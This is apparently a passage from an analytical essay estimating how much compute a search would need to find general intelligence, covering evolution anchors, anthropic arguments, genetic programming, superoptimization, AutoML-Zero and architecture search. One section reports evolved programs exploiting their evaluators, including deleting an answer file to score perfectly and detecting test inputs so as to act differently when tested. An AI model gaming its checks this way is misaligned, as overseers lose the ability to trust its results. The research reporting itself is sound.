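Lin (2022), in *A review of the Bio Anchors report*, raises the problem that nobody knows how to specify a space of possible designs that contains a generally intelligent system and is also practical to search. Extra compute does not solve this problem. No search can find a program that its building blocks cannot express, as the exponential function example in the first section showed.

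Ahuja and Schmidt list some differences that Lin sees between brains and the neural networks of 2020. Signals in a brain travel both forwards and backwards through its layers, and the rule that updates its state from moment to moment seems more complicated. A brain's architecture can also change during life, whereas a network's is usually fixed from the start. Lin suggests that one could set an upper bound by working out the size of evolution's search space and the compute needed to search it systematically, but she gives no figure.

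Evolution's search space certainly contains the human brain. But a genome produces a brain only through the chemistry of a growing embryo, and simulating that chemistry would take closer to 10^60 FLOP than 10^41. Artificial neural networks take much less compute to simulate, but the space of network diagrams may contain no generally intelligent system, or none that a series of small changes can reach. The 10^41 figure is based on the compute needed for artificial networks, but it also assumes that the search will succeed, which is guaranteed only for real biology.

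### Whether Earth was lucky

Shulman and Bostrom describe two possible worlds. In Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the first nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. In Hard Intelligence, workable designs are so rare that only one planet in 10^1000 does. In both worlds, every civilisation finds that evolution produced its ancestors. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some places contain observers. If Hard Intelligence is true, repeating Earth's 10^41 FLOP of evolution will almost certainly fail to produce human-level intelligence.

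How much the fact of our existence shows depends on an unsettled question about probability. Suppose that God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find that your room is one of the first ten. There are two leading approaches to working out how the coin fell:

- The self-sampling assumption (SSA) tells you to reason as though you were a random member of some reference class, such as everyone in the rooms. After heads, everybody is in the first ten rooms, and after tails only 1% of people are, so the probability of heads is 100/101.
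- The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that your existence is itself evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, which exactly cancels the evidence from the room number, so heads and tails are equally likely.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) strongly favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily. A universe in which intelligence evolves on most planets with life contains about 10^1000 times as many observers like us as one in which it is hard to evolve, so SIA makes that hypothesis more probable by the same factor. Shulman and Bostrom admit that this conclusion may seem too strong to draw from almost no evidence. Anyone who accepts SIA and gives even the slightest probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us must also become certain that such a world is real.

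Under SSA, if the reference class consists of evolved intelligent beings, our existence is not evidence for either of the two worlds over the other. The evidence has to come from events that observers would not necessarily find in their past.

Clever animals have evolved outside the human line. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses still evolved memory, visual communication and tool use, and crows and elephants evolved comparable abilities separately from humans. Getting from a primitive nervous system to a fairly sophisticated brain therefore can't be extremely hard. Shulman says in a set of slides that this leaves three possibilities: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, the step from crow or chimpanzee to human is hard, or the common ancestor happened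 to have a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend.

The timing of evolution provides further evidence. Consider a "hard step" to be one that would on average take longer than the whole period in which a planet is habitable. If intelligence requires n such steps in a row, the chance of completing them all within a time t is proportional to t^n. Among planets where all n steps happen before the habitable period T ends, the share that finish by time t is therefore

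(t/T)^n

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will probably stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. If intelligence required seven hard (very unlikely) evolutionary steps, only about 21% of the planets where it evolved would have reached it this early, according to work by the economist Robin Hanson that Shulman and Bostrom cite. The share falls to about 1% with twenty steps and about two in 100,000 with fifty, so intelligence probably did not need dozens of hard steps. The same model implies that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lines separated.

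This does not rule out a few steps that were each astronomically unlikely, because we would see much the same success on Earth however unlikely they were. *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes how one such step might go unnoticed. In its scenario, ordinary selection improves one part of the brain while another part works badly. A vastly better version of the bad part then appears by luck, and ordinary selection resumes. Most of the difficulty of designing intelligence would lie in that one step, even though the record before and after it would look like steady progress.

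Luck may add less to the compute estimate than these probabilities suggest. Ahuja and Schmidt report an estimate by Ege Erdil that the correction is at most about six orders of magnitude. The estimate depends heavily on a model of Hanson's in which only one planet in 10^20 gives rise to a civilisation that expands through space. The correction is much smaller than 10^20 because one long simulation is much more efficient than many short ones. For example, if the chance of success rises with the sixth power of time, simulating a single planet for 2,000 times longer raises the chance by a factor of about 10^20. Erdil also considers it possible that no correction is necessary, because the abilities that matter for general intelligence seem to have developed within the last ten million years, while the model puts the most recent hard step around 300 million years ago. The correction would be far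 larger if anything like Hard Intelligence were true.

### Estimates from energy

Erdil also proposes an estimate that doesn't depend on counting neurons. The Earth absorbs about 4 × 10^24 joules of sunlight a year. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which is about 3 × 10^-23 joules at a temperature of 3 kelvin. The Earth's energy could therefore pay for about 10^47 erasures a year. As Ahuja and Schmidt set it out, Erdil then makes several reductions:

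- two or three orders of magnitude because one FLOP probably took 100 to 1,000 erasures;
- four or five because real physical systems are much less efficient than the theoretical limit;
- two or three because most sunlight did nothing for evolution;
- two because the Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin rather than 3.

He estimates 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. Setting all the reductions to their smallest or largest values gives a range of 10^43 to 10^46 FLOP for the total.

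Ahuja and Schmidt try to tighten the bound by using the efficiency of a human instead of the Landauer limit. They calculate how much computation the energy absorbed by the Earth could have powered at the efficiency of a human body or a human brain. They regard the results, 2 × 10^40 FLOP for the body and 6 × 10^40 for the brain, as upper bounds because most sunlight isn't used to process information. Their best guesses are much lower, at about 2 × 10^37 FLOP for the body and 9 × 10^37 for the brain.

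These upper bounds look too low for the method as described. Over a billion years the Earth absorbs 4 × 10^33 joules. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on about 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule, so the total should be about 2 × 10^47 FLOP, more than a million times the 6 × 10^40 given for the brain. The lower figure requires assuming either that the brain performs far fewer FLOP per joule or that only a tiny fraction of the energy counts. Both are possible, but then the result depends on guesses about as uncertain as Cotra's, and the claim that it improves on 10^41 is weak.

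Energy estimates also have the more basic problem, as Ahuja and Schmidt themselves point out, that simulating a physical process can take much more energy than the process does. Even an exact count of the computation in evolution would not set an upper limit on the compute needed to reproduce it on a computer.

### Whether the comparison is relevant at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, rejects biological anchors altogether. He argues that the compute needed for AI depends on which algorithms people have, and that the important advances come from new kinds of algorithm rather than steady improvement. If he is right, knowing how much computation animal brains perform helps very little in predicting when people will build an intelligent machine. Ahuja and Schmidt repeat Scott Alexander's comparison with a Victorian scientist who tries to predict space travel by measuring the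 growth of ships and waiting for one as large as the moon. They also cite the reply that researchers usually find the best algorithms for a given amount of compute soon after it becomes available, so hardware would still be the main constraint.

Events since 2020 partly support each side. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that progress has been about as smooth and measurable as Cotra expected, and that the kind of revolution Yudkowsky described has not happened. But Cotra's forecast, which centred on the 2050s, now looks too late, and by 2022 she had moved her own estimate to 2040. Alexander mainly blames her assumption that algorithmic efficiency would grow by about 30% a year, when the actual figure was about 200%. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the hard part was always estimating how much compute human-level AI needs, and that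 Cotra got this seriously wrong.

Yudkowsky's objection matters less for program search than for forecasting. He mainly gives reasons to expect that people will build capable AI with far less than 10^41 FLOP because they will know something useful about how to do it. They could still need 10^41 FLOP or more if they knew nothing. Experience so far is consistent with this. By the estimate that Ahuja and Schmidt cite, training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which the nematodes in Cotra's estimate would perform in about two seconds. But GPT-4's designers chose its architecture and trained it with gradients on text that humans had written, so its training compute is little evidence of how much a search without this knowledge would need.

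### The gap to current training runs

As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for a training run was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4, and there have probably been larger runs since. The evolution anchor is 2 × 10^14 times as large. If the compute in the largest runs grew fivefold every year, each order of magnitude would take 1.4 years, and closing the gap would take about twenty. The same calculation for the other estimates gives:

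| Estimate | Total FLOP | Years at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt, best guess from brain energy | 9 × 10^37 | 16 |
| Cotra, nematode neurons | 10^41 | 20 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, most abstract neurons | 3 × 10^41 | 21 |
| Erdil, Landauer limit with reductions | 10^45 | 26 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, most detailed neurons | 3 × 10^51 | 35 |
| Meandering Moose, every atom | 10^60 | 48 |

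Fivefold annual growth may be too high an estimate. Alexander cites an estimate of 3.6 times a year from the research organisation Epoch AI, which would lengthen the twenty years to about 26. He also cites a threefold annual gain from better algorithms, but that gain is for training neural networks, and there is little reason to expect the same in simulating worms.

A more serious problem is that growth at either rate depends heavily on rising budgets. Suppose that the largest run costs $500 million today and that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, the rate Shulman and Bostrom observed. To get fivefold annual growth in compute, developers would have to multiply their spending by about 3.5 each year. In less than ten years, a single run would cost $100 trillion, roughly the annual output of the world economy. With a fixed budget, hardware progress alone would take about 96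 years to close the gap.

Supplying the energy would be at least as difficult. An A100 chip draws up to 400 watts, so even at its full listed speed, 10^41 FLOP would take about 1.3 × 10^29 joules, as much energy as the Earth absorbs from sunlight in 32,000 years. Chips as efficient as a human brain, by Cotra's figure for the brain, would still need 500 years' worth. At the Landauer limit, the physical minimum energy for erasing a bit, the same computation would take between 1% and 7% of one year's sunlight, assuming a temperature of 300 kelvin and 100 to 1,000 erasures per FLOP. But that requires hardware at least several hundred thousand times more efficient than the A100, and nobody knows how to build it.

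### What a more efficient search could save

People trying to create intelligence would not have to repeat evolution's inefficiencies. Shulman and Bostrom point out that natural selection did not specifically favor intelligence, and often worked against it, because a larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. In a dangerous environment, most animals die before they can benefit from a better ability to learn. Much selection was unrelated to intelligence, such as that driven by the contest between parasites and immune systems. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it can get stuck with a design that a person would see how to improve.

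Cotra adds that animal populations were probably far larger than an efficient search would need, since their size depended on the available food. Survival was also a very noisy test of ability, because a clever animal can easily starve. Marius Hobbhahn, another critic of her report, considers evolutionary algorithms so inefficient that he would cut the evolution anchor's weight from 10% to 3%.

A search would have to cut the compute by about fourteen orders of magnitude to get from 10^41 FLOP down to the size of the Grok 4 run. Shulman and Bostrom say that, for all anyone knows, the reduction could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A search for intelligence might therefore be feasible already, or might remain infeasible for a very long time. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the reduction is large enough to make the argument from evolutionary algorithms work.

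Some ways to save compute require little knowledge of how intelligence works, such as leaving out parasites, running a smaller population or repeating a noisy test. Others require much more. For example, Shulman and Bostrom suggest using a smooth progression of increasingly difficult intelligence tests, but nobody yet knows which abilities lead by small steps from a worm to a human.

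## Experiments that evolve or enumerate programs without a language model

Biological evolution succeeded once, and nobody can repeat it under controlled conditions. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have run many smaller searches for programs, and they know roughly how many candidates each search tried, how long it took and what people supplied by hand.

### Crossover between two trees

Genetic programming usually represents a program as a tree in which each function sits above its inputs. Crossover replaces a branch of one parent with a branch of another. Suppose that the target is x² + x + 1 and that the evaluator tests each program at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The square brackets mark the branches that crossover has picked at random:

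```
  Parent A          Parent B               Child

      +                 ×                    +
     / \               / \                 /   \
    ×  [1]           [+]  2               ×     +
   / \               / \                 / \   / \
  x   x             x   1               x   x x   1
```

Parent A is right only at x = 0 and Parent B is never right, but the child is right everywhere. Such luck is fairly common in trees this small. There are 25 ways to put a branch of B into A, and three of them give a correct program. The example also shows a weakness of selection, since a search that keeps only high scorers would probably have discarded B, which passes no tests but contains the part A is missing.

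### Koza's human-competitive results

In *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, Koza (2010) lists 76 results that he considers competitive with human work, including electrical circuits, controllers for machinery, optical lenses and an antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 mission. A result qualifies if it meets any of eight criteria, such as matching a previously patented invention or performing comparably to human entrants in a contest. This standard is lower than the term "human-competitive" suggests. One result rediscovers a filter circuit that George Campbell patented in 1917, and another is a soccer program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 programs written by people.

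Spector, Clark and colleagues used genetic programming to find certain expressions in finite algebras, which are systems of arithmetic small enough to define completely in a table. Their searches beat every earlier method by several orders of magnitude in either time taken or expression size.

Koza's own group produced 28 of the results between 1987 and 2002, on five computers:

| Computer | Years | Speed relative to the first | Results |
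|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Instruments Lisp machine | 1987–1994 | 1 | 0 |
| 64-node Transtech | 1994–1997 | 9 | 2 |
| 64-node Parsytec | 1995–2000 | 204 | 12 |
| 70-node Alpha | 1999–2001 | 1,481 | 2 |
| 1,000-node Pentium II | 2000–2002 | 13,900 | 12 |

The last of these had enough memory for a population of ten million programs with up to 3,000 elements each. If scoring a program took a tenth of a second, one generation took about a quarter of an hour. The group's runs lasted 3.4 days on average. The group used 80-hour runs of about 10^17 processor cycles to match six circuits that other people had patented after 2000. A 28.8-day run produced two new controller designs, which Koza and his colleagues patented.

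These are small amounts of computation today. If each cycle performs about one operation, an 80-hour run used as much compute as writing 50 candidates with the 100-billion-parameter language model in the first section. Many of the problems needed much less compute. In 1999, a ten-node cluster that cost $18,000 could solve any of 14 of them in a couple of days.

Koza argues that the results improved with computing power, from toy problems on the Lisp machine to patentable inventions in the month-long run, which used about 130,000 times as much computing. The results did improve, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from hardware, because his group had the same fifteen years to improve its methods and the number of results per machine does not rise steadily. Even by his account, each step up to a better kind of result took about ten times as much computing as the one before.

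### What Koza's group supplied by hand

Koza emphasises that choosing the building blocks required little knowledge. None of them includes a rule for designing a good lens, antenna or circuit. For lenses, the main building block inserts a surface of a given curvature and material at a given distance from the previous one. For antennas, it adds a straight piece of wire of a given length at a given angle. Circuits use ordinary components such as capacitors, inductors and transistors, along with ways of connecting them.

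This is fair about the building blocks, but the evaluators contained far more knowledge. A simulator scores a circuit by calculating how currents flow through it, and people took a long time to work out the physics and write the software. The building blocks for controllers were also fairly advanced, since they included integrators, differentiators and other parts that control engineers had already found useful.

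Genetic programming matched the function of all twelve patented designs that Koza's group attempted, six circuits and six lens systems. The searches did not depend on knowing how a particular invention worked. Only two of the evolved designs infringed the original patents. The others either used the same principle in a different structure or solved the problem in a new way.

These problems probably also had unusually helpful fitness landscapes. A single capacitor already filters a signal to some degree. In the run that rediscovered Campbell's filter, the best circuit in the first generation had one capacitor, and the final circuit was a ladder of seven rungs, each with a capacitor and an inductor. If every extra rung improves the filter a little, selection can guide the search at each step. Few computer programs improve this steadily as code is added.

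### Searching machine code

Compilers translate programs into machine code using fixed rules, and the result is rarely the fastest code possible. *Superoptimizer* (Massalin, 1987) describes a tool that instead tries every sequence of instructions, shortest first, until one computes the required function. To save time, it runs each sequence on test inputs rather than proving it correct. *Superoptimizer* (Cox, 2008) explains that the sequences that pass are usually correct and that a person can check them afterwards.

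One of Massalin's examples finds the sign of a number (−1, 0 or 1) in three instructions:

1. `cwd` sets the register dx to −1 if the number in ax is negative, and to 0 otherwise.
2. `neg ax` reverses the sign of the number. As a side effect, it sets a single "carry" bit to 1 unless the number was 0.
3. `adc dx, dx` adds dx to itself and then adds the carry bit.

A negative number gives −1 − 1 + 1 = −1, zero gives 0, and a positive number gives 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. The program needs no comparisons or jumps, and the search found it without being given the method.

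Massalin's tool found programs of up to 12 instructions in several hours on a 16 MHz computer, but only when restricted to 10 to 15 types of instruction. Even ten types in twelve positions give 10^12 sequences. Spending one clock cycle on each would have taken 17 hours, so the search must have ruled out most of them without running them. *Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler* (Granlund and Kenner, 1992) took up the method, which had attracted little attention until then. A later system by Bansal handled much more of a modern instruction set but produced programs of at most three instructions.

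Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, gave up on trying every program. Their system, STOKE, starts from a correct but slow program and looks for a faster one that does the same thing. It makes random changes to a candidate and gives each version a cost:

cost = number of wrong output bits on the tests + estimated running time

STOKE keeps any change that lowers the cost. It keeps a change that raises the cost with probability e^(−β × increase), where β is a constant, so it often accepts small increases but rarely large ones. This lets the search pass through worse programs on the way to better ones. Counting wrong bits gives partial credit to almost correct programs and is much faster than proving that two programs are equivalent, which the system could do fewer than 100 times a second.

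STOKE's best-known result is an 11-instruction version of a routine in the encryption library OpenSSL that multiplies large numbers. It is 1.6 times as fast as the output of a standard compiler on its highest setting, and slightly faster than code an expert wrote by hand. The processor has nearly 400 types of instruction, so there are about 4 × 10^28 possible 11-instruction sequences, before counting the choice of registers. *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) builds on STOKE by learning which changes to propose.

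STOKE was given a slow program that already specified exactly what to compute, and it handles only code without loops. Its results are good evidence that search can beat experts at rewriting a dozen instructions, but weak evidence about longer programs that nobody has written before.

### Ordinary programming tasks

Writing a program from examples of what it should do is a better test. Researchers in genetic programming mostly use two sets of such problems. PSB1, from 2015, has 29 problems, which *Recent Developments in Program Synthesis with Evolutionary Algorithms* (2021) describes as intended for programming novices. Between them, the systems in 54 papers on PSB1 solved 26 of the 29. PSB2, from 2021, has 25 somewhat harder problems from coding competitions and university courses.

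Much of the progress came from lexicase selection, a better way of choosing parents. It puts the tests in a random order and goes through them one at a time, keeping only the candidates that do best on each, until one remains. Suppose one program passes six of ten tests, while another passes only one, which every other program fails. Selection by total score would almost always prefer the first program, but lexicase selection chooses the second whenever that one test comes first, which happens one time in ten. The population is therefore more likely to keep programs that can do one part of the job, such as Parent B in the crossover example. *Probabilistic Lexicase Selection* (2023) calls lexicase selection a state-of-the-art approach to program synthesis.

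Down-sampled lexicase selection scores each generation on a random subset of the tests. With a quarter of the tests, a search can run for four times as many generations with about the same amount of computation. *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (Hernandez, Saini and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which standard lexicase selection solved 13 of the PSB2 tasks and the down-sampled version solved 17.

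Hernandez and colleagues also compare PushGP, a leading genetic programming system, with GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. PushGP received only examples of inputs and correct outputs. GPT-4o received the same examples, a description in English, or both. Each system had 100 attempts at every task, and the table counts a task as solved if at least one attempt passed every test, including tests that the system had not seen:

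| System and what it received | Tasks solved, 200 examples | Tasks solved, 50 examples |
|---|---|---|
| PushGP, examples | 17 | 14 |
| GPT-4o, examples | 15 | 14 |
| GPT-4o, description | 13 | 13 |
| GPT-4o, both | 18 | 18 |

The scoring rule favors PushGP, making it look about as good as GPT-4o here. PushGP succeeded in more than half of its runs on only five tasks, while GPT-4o with both kinds of information succeeded in more than 90 of 100 attempts on eleven. GPT-4o wrote one program per attempt, whereas a PushGP run has 1,000 programs in each of 1,200 generations and so scores 1.2 million candidates. Each generation uses a quarter of the 200 examples, so a run executes programs about 60 million times.

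On the other hand, that comparison leaves out GPT-4o's training, during which it may have seen many of these tasks, since most of them come from public websites. PushGP started from nothing and solved five tasks that GPT-4o never did, including Snow Day, which it solved in 12 of 100 runs. On a task called Fuel Cost, GPT-4o succeeded twice in 100 attempts when it had only examples, and every time when it had a description. The description, which PushGP never receives, contains a good deal of knowledge about how to do the task. Newer language models would probably solve more of these tasks. PushGP's results are also weak evidence about large search budgets, because its runs were short by the standards of Koza's cluster.

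### Self-replicating programs from random code

All of these searches need an evaluator. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, did without one. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each consisting of 64 random bytes. The language, BFF, has ten instructions, which move two pointers, add or subtract one, copy a byte and repeat a block of code. Other byte values do nothing. The experiment then repeats these steps:

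1. Pick two programs at random and join them into one of 128 bytes.
2. Run the result for up to 8,192 steps, during which it can overwrite any part of itself.
3. Cut it in half and put both halves back.

In 40% of 1,000 runs, programs that copy themselves over their partners took over the soup within about 16,000 rounds, or about a billion interactions if every program takes part once a round. The share of runs with a takeover did not fall when Agüera y Arcas and colleagues turned off random mutations. Only three of 1,000 runs showed a takeover in the first 128 rounds, which suggests that replicators were not usually present at the start. The researchers concluded that self-replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another.

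A follow-up from the same Google team has largely overturned this explanation. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that recognises a replicator when it first appears, before it spreads. In their main version of the language, the soup produced one after an average of five million tested programs. They then compared the soup with blind search:

| Source of candidates | Programs tested per replicator |
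|---|---|
| Random bytes | 29 million |
| Interacting programs in the soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, but with the number 64 more common | 94,000 |

Blind search outperforms the soup if it draws instructions more often. The number 64 also helps because it is the length of a program, and a replicator can use it to place one pointer one program ahead of the other. These two small pieces of knowledge make blind search about 300 times as fast. Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction between programs is not an unusually powerful way to search. Interaction is still necessary for a replicator to spread once it exists.

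A replicator is easy to find because very little of it has to be right. One random 512-bit program in 29 million is a replicator, which is about the same odds as guessing 25 bits correctly. The odds depend heavily on the language. In SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, the shortest replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write by hand takes 60 bytes. A variant of SUBLEQ has a 25-byte replicator. No replicators arose in either language, even after billions of executions. If all 25 bytes had to be exactly right, a random program would succeed about once in 10^60 tries.

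These replicators copy bytes but do nothing else useful. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that John Koza had already found replicators in Lisp through random search. In Avida, an older system, programs evolve to perform calculations, but only because the researchers reward them with extra running time. Avida also starts from a replicator that people wrote, as Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out.

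### Evaluator exploits in digital evolution

Once people write an evaluator, evolution often exploits it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects cases from researchers who saw this happen.

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures and scored them on how fast they moved across the ground. He hoped they would walk or crawl, but some grew into tall, rigid towers and fell over, which gave them a high speed during the short test.

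GenProg, a tool that evolves repairs for faulty programs, produced the empty-list exploit from the first section when researchers used it to repair a sorting program. In another case, the evaluator compared a program's output with a file of correct answers. One candidate received a perfect score by deleting the file and outputting nothing.

In Avida, Charles Ofria wanted to stop mutations from making programs replicate faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed the fast ones. The population still sped up, because the programs had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test's inputs. When Ofria made those inputs resemble the normal ones, some programs evolved to speed up only at random, so they sometimes passed the test.

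Anecdotes cannot show how common such exploits are. In each case, the researchers could tell that something had gone wrong because they already knew what a good solution looked like. Someone who uses search to build something that nobody understands may lack that knowledge.

### Why these methods stall on long programs

Random changes usually do more damage to a longer program. PushGP's mutation rate in the comparison with GPT-4o was 9%. If every instruction in a program is necessary and mutation spoils each one with roughly that probability, a program of ten instructions survives intact 39% of the time, while one of 100 instructions survives about once in 12,500 copies. Reducing the rate protects long programs but slows the search.

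Crossover has a similar problem, because a branch that is useful in one program often depends on code that isn't copied with it. For instance, a loop may rely on a counter that only the original program sets to zero. PushGP's most successful settings use no crossover. Knierim and colleagues still believe that biology makes powerful use of recombination, but they consider it an open problem to find a good equivalent for programs.

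Programs also tend to grow without improving, which researchers call code bloat. Useless code can protect a program because a random change is then more likely to hit something that doesn't matter. If ten of a program's instructions affect its output, a random change to a single instruction hits one of them half the time when the program has 20 instructions, but only a tenth of the time when it has 100. The bloated version therefore leaves more working offspring, although it scores no better. It also takes longer to run, and a change that misses the working code cannot improve the program. A related effect appeared in one experiment in *Computational Life*, where replicators evolved long stretches of useless code, which made execution less likely to begin in the middle of the working part.

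The most serious obstacle is probably the flat fitness landscape, since in most software a half-finished program passes about as many tests as an empty one. Koza observes that the best program in the first generation usually has only one or a few working parts, because several parts are useful together only if they are connected correctly and have compatible settings. Lexicase selection helps only when some program passes a test that the others fail.

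Researchers have tried two main ways around these obstacles. FunSearch and later systems replace random changes with edits from a language model, which are much more likely to leave a program working. AutoML-Zero keeps random changes but searches for learning algorithms, which can be short and still learn complicated behaviour from data.

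## Experiments that search for learning algorithms and neural networks

Searching for a learning algorithm requires finding much less than searching for the finished system, because the system learns most of what it knows from data. Searches for learning algorithms are also more relevant to whether search can build AI, since today's most capable AI systems are neural networks that got their abilities through learning.

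### AutoML-Zero

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, evolved complete learning algorithms from empty programs. Each candidate consists of three functions:

- Setup runs once, at the start, and can put initial values in memory.
- Predict receives an example, such as an image, and leaves its answer at a fixed place in memory.
- Learn also receives the correct answer and can change anything in memory.

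The evaluator runs Setup, alternates between Predict and Learn on the training examples, and then measures how well Predict does on new examples. A candidate's score is its median accuracy over several tasks.

The building blocks are 65 operations on numbers, vectors and matrices, all from high-school mathematics or below. Real and colleagues deliberately left out derivatives, so a program that learns by gradient descent has to compute gradients from the remaining operations. At each step, the search draws ten programs from the population, copies the best one, usually with a random change, and then removes the oldest program in the population. The change can add or remove an instruction, alter an instruction's input or output, or replace a whole function with random instructions.

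Acceptable programs were very rare even for easy tasks. On the easiest, linear regression (here, predicting a weighted sum of eight numbers), only one random program in ten million did better than a standard hand-written method, even though the researchers had allowed only the necessary operations and fixed the length of each function to that of a known solution. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on this task. On other simple tasks, acceptable programs were as rare as one in 10^12, and evolution's advantage grew as they became rarer.

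The best-known result is the rediscovery of backpropagation. The data came from "teacher" networks with two layers and random weights, so a solution certainly existed. With a single teacher, the evolved program simply stored that teacher's weights as constants. This could not work for a hundred teachers at once, and the search instead evolved a program that learns the weights. For an input x it computes

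prediction = w · max(0, Mx)

where M and w are the weights of the two layers. If the error is the correct answer minus the prediction, and η is a constant that sets the size of each step, Learn then makes two changes:

- It adds η × error × w_i × x_j to the weight in M that connects input j to unit i, provided that unit i is active, meaning that its value in Mx is positive.
- It adds η × error to w_i for every active unit i.

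The first change is exactly the one backpropagation would make. The second has the right sign but the wrong size, because it doesn't depend on how strongly each unit responded.

This result is impressive, but the search space was designed around a known solution. Predict could use only three operations and Learn only eight, all chosen because they appear in a two-layer network trained by gradient descent. The lengths were also fixed, at three instructions for Predict and nine for Learn. The experiment shows that evolution can assemble backpropagation when given the right operations and program lengths, which is much easier than finding it among all possible programs.

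A second experiment searched a much larger space, with 58 operations and up to 45 instructions in Learn. The programs had to distinguish between two of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny images. Each run used 10,000 processor cores for five days. At the stated speed of 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second per core, that is between 9 × 10^12 and 4 × 10^13 candidates. The number of distinct programs is smaller, since the speed depends partly on recognising duplicates and reusing their scores. If a core performs 10^10 FLOP/s, each run took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which an A100 at its listed speed could do in less than two days.

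In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved algorithm did better than a hand-designed two-layer network on pairs of classes that the search had not used. The best evolved algorithm reached 84.1% accuracy on full-size images, compared with 82.2% for the two-layer network, which the researchers had tuned with the same total compute. The evolved algorithm scaled its gradients to a standard length, multiplied inputs together and made predictions with the sum of all its past weights. Researchers already knew all three techniques but had not built them into the search. The algorithm was still far less accurate than the best image classifiers of the time, which could sort CIFAR-10 into all ten classes with more than 97% accuracy, although they trained on more images.

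People had supplied the size of the memory, the rule that examples arrive one at a time, the division into three functions and the loop that runs them. The language has no loops of its own, so a search would have to discover each layer of a deep network separately. The language also can't express convolution, which applies the same small filter all over an image and which good image classifiers relied on.

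The researchers also had to repair some of the evolved programs. A program might set its learning rate to the length of some vector because that length happened to be a good value on the small search tasks. It then failed on larger images until the researchers found that line and replaced the length with a constant.

More compute helped, but only once people had improved the search. In a simplified version of the experiment, Real and colleagues counted how often a run beat a plain neural network:

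| Processor cores, each for five days | Basic evolutionary search | With four improvements |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 53% |

The improvements were to exchange programs between cores, recognise duplicates, add tasks with handwritten digits and stop weak candidates early. They require knowledge about searching, but not about how a good learning algorithm works. In this experiment, using a hundred times as much compute did not make up for leaving them out.

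### Architecture search and its falling cost

Neural architecture search is narrower than the search for learning algorithms, because it looks only for a good arrangement of layers and uses gradient descent to train the network. The compute it required fell by a factor of more than 10,000 in about two years, largely because researchers found ways to avoid training every candidate.

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) used a small neural network, the controller, to write descriptions of larger ones. For each layer, the controller chose from short menus, such as a filter height of 1, 3, 5 or 7. The system trained each larger network on CIFAR-10 and used its accuracy as a reward for the controller. Through reinforcement learning, the controller became more likely to make choices that led to high rewards. After 12,800 candidates, the best network had an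 error rate of 3.65%, 0.09 percentage points lower than a similar network designed by people.

The search used 800 GPUs at a time, but sources disagree about how long it took. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) gives 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days (printed as GPU-hours, evidently by mistake). Of two surveys titled *Neural Architecture Search*, the one from 2018 gives three to four weeks and the one from 2023 gives two weeks.

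Zoph and colleagues reduced the computation needed for the search by looking for a small module, or cell, instead of a whole network. People decided in advance how to stack copies of the cell. The resulting network, NASNet, also worked on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and classified 82.7% of them correctly. This was 1.2 percentage points more than the best published human design, and NASNet used 28% less computation.

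*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) then used evolution to search the same space. Its method, which resembles the one in AutoML-Zero, found a network called AmoebaNet. The paper compared evolution, reinforcement learning and random search, running each five times on the same hardware with 20,000 candidates per run. Evolution improved fastest at first. By the end, its networks were about as accurate as those from reinforcement learning and took less compute to run, and both methods did better than random search. Each run took 3,150 GPU-days, so the fifteen runs took about 47,000 GPU-days.

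Most of this compute went into training networks whose weights were discarded after one accuracy measurement. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ENAS, a method that avoids this waste by reusing weights across candidates. It treats every candidate as a path through one large network that contains all the possible connections and operations. Two candidates that use the same operation in the same place share its weights. Training one candidate therefore partly trains many others, and the search can score a new candidate without training it from scratch.

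| Search | Hardware and time | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | 800 K40s for two to four weeks | 11,200 to 22,400 |
| NASNet | 500 P100s for four days | 2,000 |
| AmoebaNet | 450 K40s for about seven days | 3,150 |
| ENAS | one GTX 1080 Ti for under 16 hours | less than 0.7 |

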